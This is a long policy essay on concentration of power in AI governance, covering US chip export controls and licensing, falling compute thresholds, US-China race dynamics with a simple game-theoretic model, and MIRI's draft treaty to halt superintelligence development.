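The United States has used export controls more than any other instrument on this list, so they offer the best evidence of what happens when a government can grant or refuse permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls.

The most ambitious attempt to control chip sales was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that 18 allied countries could buy advanced chips without limit, while 23 countries under arms embargoes, including China, could expect to be refused. Every other country could buy, by default, 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 3% of what OpenAI alone was using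 at the end of 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Policy towards China loosened in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from an American customer. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter ships for use in the United States. President Trump had announced that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds.

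By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If each were about as fast as an H100, together they would provide half as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Still, a few officials in Washington were deciding how much computing power individual Chinese companies could have.

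Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them in other countries. A rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 restricts this. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre that will give a company based in China, or in another listed country, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign data centre also needs American permission to start renting capacity above the limit to a Chinese company on chips it already owns.

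The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. A Malaysian firm that wants to build a data centre in Malaysia must therefore apply for a licence that Microsoft does not need. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, whatever the rule's effect on Chinese developers.

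BIS also expanded its own authority. It had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was a service and so fell outside export law, which covers goods, software and technology. It had also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS now appears to claim this power without the new statute. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, a position that surprised many of the companies involved.

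In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block an export licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The White House adviser David Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a complaint that it would tie the president's hands. It might constrain the president little, because a president can veto a joint resolution and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto.

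By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None was yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips.
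- The Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch firm ASML.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or of monitoring inventories.

Chip tracking appears easier than the industry has claimed. In March 2026 a trade association that includes Nvidia called the proposed requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. At the end of November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-location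 software.

The Chip Security Act would let officials find a smuggled chip but not disable it. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. This could let the government switch processors off. Because Nvidia dominates the market, an American law of this kind could cover most AI hardware sold worldwide. Even a French or Indian company with no connection to smuggling would then need the US government's continued approval to run its processors.

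### Certifying without building

A government could hold all these powers without training any models itself. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in March 2026 that domestic regulation therefore need not concentrate the power to build AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft without making any, and a drug regulator can oversee many drug companies. AI companies could likewise go on competing and keeping their methods secret from one another. Before taking a dangerous step, each would submit a safety case (a documented argument that the step is safe enough) to a government body that is not competing to build AI.

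Carlsmith grants that the power to permit or halt AI development may be worrying in itself, but replies that governments already have such power over new technologies in general. He limits the argument to domestic regulation, because rival states have no neutral body they could trust with their secrets.

A licensing body can decide who builds first, even though it needs no models or data centres of its own and can license five companies as easily as one. The leading developers are only weeks apart. If a regulator approves one company's training run in January and its rival's in April, it creates a lead longer than most of those that companies have recently won by their own efforts. An aircraft maker whose certificate comes three months late loses some sales, but an AI company could lose far more if its rival spends those months using the approved model to build the next one.

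Standards are also much less settled for AI than for aviation. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that aviation risk can be measured from historical data and known kinds of failure, whereas advanced AI systems are new and may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. An applicant who meets a precise standard can demand approval, and a court can check the decision. A vague standard leaves more to officials' judgement, which gives companies more reason to lobby them.

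A capable regulator can come to depend on the companies it regulates. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. An AI regulator would be more tempted to delegate, because a handful of companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

The chip controls offer mixed evidence of capture. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill to give American companies first claim on advanced chips, and Congress dropped the measure from the defence bill in 2025. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a major Nvidia customer, raises more serious questions. Citing the *New York Times*, Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted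 the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department. Nvidia could have talked the regulator out of an inquiry, or this could have been the ordinary way to handle a suspected crime. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed remains under criminal investigation.

The government can also influence Nvidia. When the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a scandal connected with Megaspeed, President Trump lobbied the board, which reinstated him 11 days later. Trump's administration decides case by case whether Nvidia may sell some of its most valuable products to China, so the board would find it hard to ignore his wishes even if he never mentioned licences.

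Export control is a poor model for a domestic AI regulator in one respect, because the law exempts export rules from some of the procedures that Heim and colleagues recommend. BIS issued the January rule on China without proposing it first or inviting public comment, and the rule took effect on the day of publication. The agency invited comments on the November rule only after issuing it. A domestic licensing statute could require consultation and allow appeals to the courts. If a government instead based its AI licensing on national security powers, the comparison with an aviation authority would be much weaker.

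Compliance costs can concentrate the power to build advanced AI even if every official is honest. Suppose that preparing a safety case costs $20 million a year whatever the size of the company. That would be 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but a negligible expense for Anthropic, which spends billions every quarter. Investors might also prefer companies that already have a licence.

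One remedy is to exempt small firms, as Illinois SB 315 does with a revenue threshold. This avoids the worst effect of a fixed cost, but a large customer may still insist on the same paperwork from an exempt supplier. A revenue threshold also assumes that firms with little revenue cannot build dangerous models. The cost of compute makes that a fair assumption for now, but it gets weaker every year.

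These objections have to be weighed against the situation without a regulator, in which private companies decide who gets scarce chips and data centres, and a developer they turn away has no right to a hearing or an explanation. A licensing body with published standards and a right of appeal could be easier to challenge than those companies. But a developer would then need both a licence and a company willing to sell or rent it the chips.

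### Better algorithms and falling thresholds

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year. The faster algorithms improve, the faster the threshold would have to fall to hold capability at the same level.

The usual estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which Carlsmith quotes. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If *h* is the halving time, a limit that starts at *L* and is meant to hold capability constant must fall after a time *t* to

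*L* × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If efficiency doubles every eight months, it doubles four and a half times in three years. To offset that gain, a limit of 10^25 FLOP must fall by a factor of about 23, to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, the limit must fall by a factor of 216, to about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The same calculation shows how long a leader's pause can hold back an actor who ignores it. An actor with a share *s* of the leader's compute catches up after *h* × log₂(1/*s*). Carlsmith gives a little over two years for an actor with 10% of the leader's compute, and about four and a half years for one with 1%. Both figures assume a halving time *h* of eight months and change a great deal with other rates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of efficiency growth from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

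| Growth in efficiency | A limit of 10^25 FLOP after three years | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required compute halves every 14 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Halves every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^23 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 6.8 × 10^22 | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
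| Sixtyfold a year | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months | 13 months |

The rate of progress during a restriction may also differ from the past rate. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause reduces the number of people working on capabilities and the compute available for experiments. AI systems that do research could speed progress up. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and that would depend partly on how well the restriction worked.

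Even moderate rates greatly reduce the hardware needed. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 of these chips for 90 days, which requires an industrial data centre. Over the same time, a run of 4.4 × 10^23 takes about 140 chips, and a run of 4.6 × 10^22 takes about 15, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. At the sixtyfold rate, one chip could do the work in a day and a half. That is an extreme estimate, but Barnett describes a similar scenario, arguing that compute controls would probably become unworkable if a dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer graphics card.

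Limits on cluster size lose their effect in the same way. On the same assumptions, a Chinese company that rents just under 750 H100s, the most that the November rule allows without a licence, would need more than a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the required compute halves every eight months, then in three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 17 days. The agency would have to cut its limit to around 33 chips for training such a model to take as long as it does now.

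Heim and colleagues argue that better algorithms also help the leading developers, so if more compute continues to produce better models, the most capable ones will still come from a few developers with enormous data centres. A regulator concerned only with the most capable models can keep watching those few. That is not enough when a danger begins at a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous after more capable models appear, and more people can afford to train one each year.

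A lower limit also covers more harmless work. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for GPT-4. A general limit low enough to cover models of that size would require biologists and chemists to apply for permission to do ordinary research. The regulator could exempt such research, but it would then have to judge the purpose of each project as well as count its operations.

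### Enforcement over time

A restriction meant to hold capability constant therefore needs wider monitoring the longer it lasts. In the first year, inspectors might visit a few dozen very large data centres. By the third, they might have to find clusters of 140 chips, or of 15, in universities, hospitals and office buildings. Developers might also learn to spread one training run over many small clusters, each below the limit. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the resulting data-traffic patterns, or that intelligence agencies could search for the operations directly.

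The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks a government would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and mentions interviewing researchers regularly about their work and tracking them, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues' registry would track chips. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody is doing secret research "extremely scary", and much worse than what compute controls require.

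Carlsmith is more hopeful than Barnett about how long compute controls can work without it. He thinks a large coalition of countries could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, though probably not for decades, if it tightened its limits as algorithms improved. Their views are similar if the compute required halves every eight months or more slowly. At the upper end of Barnett's range, a few months is about right.

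Falling thresholds also undo two protections for small actors. The first is the guardrail Heim and colleagues list first, which leaves small-scale computing alone, but a long restriction eventually has to cover such computing. The second is the revenue exemption. Once a firm with 140 chips can train a model that the law treats as dangerous, the legislature must either bring small firms under the law or let them do what the largest companies may not.

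So the added risk *r*, that the people who run a scheme use it to take or keep control, grows with time. An authority that can enter any server room, question any researcher and stop any chip could do much more harm if misused than one that inspects thirty data centres, and it would be harder to dismantle. The benefit probably does not grow to match, since Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for safety research. This favours short restrictions with a fixed end date, provided the authority cannot extend its own mandate.

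## When one country slows and its rival does not

An American law could hold every American developer to the same pace, but it would not bind developers in China. Opponents of a slowdown therefore argue that democracies would hand control of advanced AI to authoritarian states. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

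### The lost-lead objection

The objection has three premises:

1. China keeps its speed when the United States slows down.
2. The American lead is so small that any useful slowdown would use it up.
3. Whoever leads in AI decides who holds power.

Some supporters of a slowdown accept much of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to slow down without giving up the American lead. He warns that if democracies slow by more than that lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. On this view, if the United States is seven months ahead, it can spend at most seven months on safety.

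The budget is right only if the first premise is true, because a rival that learns from the leader would also slow down.

### How much China learns from the leader

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined the first two premises in December 2026 and concluded that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than most people assume. It reached this conclusion by comparing how far behind Chinese developers are with how far behind they would be if they had to work alone.

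Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. ChinaTalk starts from that figure but puts the current gap at about two months longer, because Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release quickly.

The other figure comes mainly from IFP. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. So ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind now, and estimates it would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow.

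ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Distillation is one form of it. A lab that trails by a few months can also buy training data for a fraction of the original price, copy techniques that others have proved, or steal secrets. The author therefore suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

If these figures are right, the United States could slow down by more than its present lead without falling behind. If American progress stopped today, Chinese labs could catch up in about seven months by learning from the models already released. They would then have nobody to follow, and because reaching that level on their own would have taken 13 or 14 months, they might stall near it for half a year before pulling ahead. If American labs instead worked at half speed, China would catch up after about 14 months and pull ahead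 after about 27. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean hope for would be longer than the present lead, but slightly shorter than the time Chinese labs would need to catch up on their own.

The argument is weakest on the size of the drafting effect. Based on compute, the gap should be 13 months. The observed gap is about half that, and drafting is only one possible reason for the difference. If Chinese labs use their chips better, an American slowdown would not take that advantage away. ChinaTalk doubts this explanation, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and should find efficient methods at least as fast. But Moonshot, a leading Chinese startup, attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to architectural changes and denies that the gains came from distillation.

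Recent events give ChinaTalk some support. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Another Chinese startup, Z.ai, then missed the November date for its next flagship model. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these safeguards. This account comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model, and models are often late for other reasons.

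The safeguards also complicate the argument, because the better they work, the further China falls behind but the less its labs depend on the leader. An American slowdown would then do less to slow them. The safeguards may not work for long, however. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a customer who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. A rival can train on these without seeing the model's hidden reasoning. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese labs have benefited most from following the leader in this kind of programming, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

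China might also slow down for its own reasons. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that the administration began, in effect, to approve frontier models before release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing will react the same way when a Chinese lab builds a comparable model.

### Restricted inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In the first, the government or the companies restrict the inputs to AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a substantial part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A lab that gives up half its compute therefore loses much less than half its lead.

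If 16 times the compute is worth a lead of roughly 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Larsen and Dean's example company would cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to at most 15%, or about two halvings. If all the American labs did the same and the Chinese labs changed nothing, the American lead due to compute would fall from 13 months to about six. Drafting, in which the follower learns from the leader, would reduce the lead further. If drafting still let the Chinese labs recover half the lead, the United States would keep only about three months. If it let them recover a fixed 6.5 months, the lead would disappear. The first case is more likely, since a follower has less to learn from a leader who is only slightly ahead.

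By the same calculation, chip controls can have only a limited effect on China. IFP estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Losing both would add less than three months to the US lead due to compute.

Some Chinese companies could lose far more than China as a whole. Moonshot rents its compute, preferably from foreign providers. If it loses access to all of them, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, priority access to the best Chinese chips, and profits from other businesses, all of which the startups lack. American controls may therefore leave China only somewhat further behind while concentrating its ability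 to build advanced AI in three conglomerates.

Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the 16-fold advantage will shrink and both of ChinaTalk's estimates will be out of date.

In the second scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk does not count this as slowing down, because capabilities inside the labs grow as fast as before. Suppose drafting on American releases is worth six months to Chinese labs, and American labs hold each new model back for an extra six months. The best model on sale in America is then older, so Chinese products look closer to it. But Chinese labs also wait six more months for new models to learn from,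 so the gap in capabilities between the labs stays about the same or widens.

This kind of delay protects the national lead by keeping everyone outside the leading labs further behind, including smaller American companies and ordinary users. Amodei's proposed waiting period for internal use would cancel the labs' own head start, but it would also slow American development and reduce the benefit against China.

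### How large a lead is enough

Estimates of America's current lead over China differ less than the arguments about it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an older source, estimated that America had a tenfold advantage in compute, equivalent to a lead of one to two years.

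But nobody has said how many months would be enough. Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* how people in Washington gave no clear answer when asked how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down. Qian thinks fear of losing matters more than measurement. When benchmarks show China behind, people point instead to its engineers, its electricity or its data. Qian finds these arguments weak. For example, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that doesn't make up for its shortage of chips.

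If Qian is right, a country that wants to get ahead before slowing down could put off the slowdown forever, because a 14-month lead would feel as fragile as a seven-month one. But the fear of losing a lead has some basis, since AI that speeds up AI research makes each month of lead more valuable. A gap that was harmless in 2024 might not be in 2027.

### Does the lead decide who holds power?

President Trump stated the third premise most plainly when he said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. What a country can do also depends on its factories, energy, alliances and logistics. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the assumption that one winner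 takes everything, because models are becoming interchangeable. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, were Chinese. A country with slightly worse models might also gain more from them than its rival does from better ones if it put them into factories and weapons sooner, which is roughly how Astral Codex Ten interprets China's strategy.

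These replies are convincing about the leads of the past three years, but much less so if automated research gives its first owner a permanent advantage, because a lead of a few months could then decide who holds all four powers.

But a feedback loop that strong is also the main reason for wanting a slowdown. The lost-lead objection matters little if the loop is weak, because the United States would then lose little by giving up a few months. If the loop is strong, those months may be decisive, but racing is also most dangerous then, because the risk that the winner loses control of what it has built may be decisive too.

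### Two countries and one decision

Carlsmith weighs the two dangers in a simple game. If your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. If people survive, the first builder shapes the world order, unless neither country rushed, in which case the order is a compromise.

To compare these outcomes, give your own order a value of 1, the rival's a value of *v*, the compromise a value midway between them, and extinction 0. A country that rushes is assumed to get there first. The expected values for your country are then:

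| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| You hold back | 0.4*v* | 0.45(1 + *v*) |

If the rival rushes, a country does better to rush too, because 0.4*v* is less than 0.5 even when the country values the rival's order as much as its own (*v* = 1). If the rival holds back, the country does better to hold back whenever 0.45(1 + *v*) exceeds 0.5, which happens once *v* is above about 0.11. So a country that thinks the rival's order is only an eighth as good as its own would still do best to hold back, provided the rival does too.

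This makes the game a "stag hunt" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to keep hunting the stag as long as the other does. Mutual restraint is stable in the same way, but so is a mutual race. If either country expects the other to race, it will race too, which makes a mutual race more likely.

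Trust therefore has to reach a certain level. Let *c* be the chance that the rival really holds back. Restraint is then worth *c* × 0.45(1 + *v*) + (1 − *c*) × 0.4*v*, and it beats rushing when *c* is high enough:

| Value of the rival's order (*v*) | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 91% |
| 0 | No level is enough |

A treaty with inspections would raise *c*, but no level of confidence is enough for someone who thinks that living permanently under the rival would be no better than extinction. For that person *v* is zero, and even perfect mutual restraint is worth only 0.45. If each country had an even chance of winning, a mutual race would be worth just 0.25 to the same person. This is a real prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would gain from an enforced agreement but neither could rely on goodwill. If *v* is far enough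 below zero, even an enforced agreement looks worse than a race with even odds.

The game also fails if a government does not believe in the danger. If there is no risk of extinction, rushing is worth 1 and mutual restraint is worth less for any *v* below 1. President Trump, who dismisses the danger, has no reason in this game to hold back. Carlsmith acknowledges that an actor like this would rush regardless of what others did, and might not want a general slowdown.

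Two of the game's simplifications favour rushing. First, it treats each country as a single person, although an American victory might produce an order controlled mostly by one company or one president. A citizen who feared that would value the order at less than 1 and accept restraint at a lower *v*. Second, the game allows only rushing or holding back. In practice, a country that is ahead can slow down for a few months and still be first, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This requires no trust in the rival, and if ChinaTalk is right, the leading country can slow down for more months than the benchmarks suggest.

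### Securing a lead and then setting terms

Others think democracies should gain a lead first and negotiate afterwards. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI and then use rewards and threats to bring other countries into its system of rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead would give democracies time for safety work and make rivals more willing to accept a deal.

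The later versions are more conciliatory. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls, and that this would also help efforts to engage with Chinese experts on safety. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want a longer lead to gain time and bargaining power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to *The problem with slowing down AI* in The Times of Israel, he has suggested starting with a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing standards would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because its Chinese competitors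 sell similar products for much less.

The plan would affect the four powers differently:

- **Build.** Frontier development would stay in the coalition, which in practice means a few American companies. China would fall further behind, and most of America's allies would be no closer to the frontier than they are now.
- **Use.** People in member countries would have wide access. Other countries would get access as a reward for accepting the coalition's terms, and they would have fewer alternatives if Chinese developers fell away.
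- **Permit.** The coalition would decide what others may train, although American officials already make many of these decisions through chip licences. Kumari warns that countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules.
- **Enforce.** This power would become the most concentrated of the four, since it would rest on control of the chip supply and, in the stronger versions, on military superiority through AI.

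In a January 2026 essay, Amodei worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder. Carlsmith goes further, and one of his main concerns is restraint imposed through the military dominance of one coalition, even a democratic one. A government that no longer depended on soldiers and officials could turn the same power on its own citizens.

China also has its own version of Carlsmith's game, in which *v* is the value it places on an American order. A coalition that openly seeks dominance gives Beijing reason to put *v* near zero, and Beijing would then rush even if it believed every American promise to hold back. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* has already described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from the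 governance of AI. The reply is that a rival far enough behind cannot win by rushing, so it has to negotiate even if it dislikes the terms. That might be true if the lead is two years, but it is doubtful if the lead is seven months.

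## An international halt: who decides, who enforces, who ends it

A government that distrusts its rival's promises might still accept a rule that binds both countries if it can verify its rival's compliance. The fullest proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans until people can build it safely, which could take decades.

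The treaty has to be global because a halt by only some countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. The two countries would therefore have to restrain everyone else, which raises most of the questions about power.

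### What the draft forbids

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Prior approval, approved methods only, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

Sixteen H100 chips could reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in two years. The upper limit is far below today's frontier. Epoch AI's speculative estimates are that GPT-5 took 66 times as much compute as the upper limit allows and Grok 4 took 500 times as much. Between 50 and 100 models were already over that limit by mid-2025.

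People could keep using those models, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could go on selling theirs, but a company without a frontier model could not lawfully train one while the halt lasted. This makes the draft treaty harsher on companies behind the frontier than the industry freeze that smaller companies feared, which would at least have let them keep their place. Open-weight models soften this, since anyone can run them and, within the limits, adapt them.

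Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Owners would keep their property, although some would have to move small clusters into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips. The treaty allows for devices that would let its governing council switch chips off remotely when it could not verify what they were doing.

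Because better algorithms would undermine any fixed limit on compute, the draft also restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything the treaty's officials classed as prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would still be allowed as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

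### Two governments with vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general whom the council would appoint and could recall. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

These vetoes extend to individual training runs. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, in writing and on site, before it could start. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need the consent of Washington and Beijing, unless its project qualified for an exception, such as one for medical technology. The technical body would also have to share everything it learned with the American and Chinese governments, a right the draft gives no other member.

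Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic because no halt could work without the two leading powers, neither would join on terms it disliked, and a small council can react quickly. The council could also admit other states. But the draft gives the council more power than realism requires. The council can amend the treaty, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. Other countries may send recommendations, which the council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. A country that joined on one set of terms could be bound by different ones without having voted on the change.

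Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign the treaty as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty's principles, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A council on which China has a veto and Taiwan has no seat would then oversee the monitoring of Taiwan's factories. Members would need the council's approval to sell each other chipmaking machines, so China could block new equipment for a Taiwanese factory, and the United States could block it for a Chinese one. The council could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year.

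The American and Chinese governments could also use their vetoes to block surprise inspections on their own territory, because these inspections need the council's consensus. The draft partly makes up for this by having the two countries' intelligence services check compliance independently. Blocking an inspection would also at least alarm the other government.

### Outsiders and leavers

Countries that stayed out could not get AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, though they could still rent computing power in monitored data centres. If credible evidence showed that any state was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions", up to cyberattacks and military strikes on its AI hardware.

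The draft treats any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which can justify an attack. A non-member that trained a harmless translation model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be attacked, provided the attack was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues also require that force be a last resort and that the attacker publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. The attacker may not annex territory or change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. But if the council can condemn an attack only by consensus, the United States and China could each block a verdict against themselves.

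A member may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During those months it must surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it can still be attacked afterwards if it works towards superintelligence. So joining would be close to irreversible for most countries. The United States or China could leave more easily, because only the other would be strong enough to make it hand over its chips.

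On paper, nobody would be allowed to build AI more advanced than today's best models. The companies that own those models and the chips to run them would largely keep the power to use them. Two governments would hold nearly all the power to permit further development and most of the power to enforce the halt.

### Plan A and Plan S

Larsen and Dean say a more durable arrangement should follow the year gained by their compute cap, and they name two candidates. Plan S is their label for MIRI's international agreement, and Plan A comes from their own organisation, the AI Futures Project.

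AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends its Plan A scenario but does not predict it. In it, the American and Chinese governments step in, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI takes about five years to reach the level of top human experts. Developers go further only once they are very confident that they can align the result, which takes another five years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would advance slowly under a "verified slowdown".

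In Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it for 80,000 Hours, each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. There would be no single global regulator. They report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the checking equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. As a last resort, a country could destroy the compute of a country that cheated.

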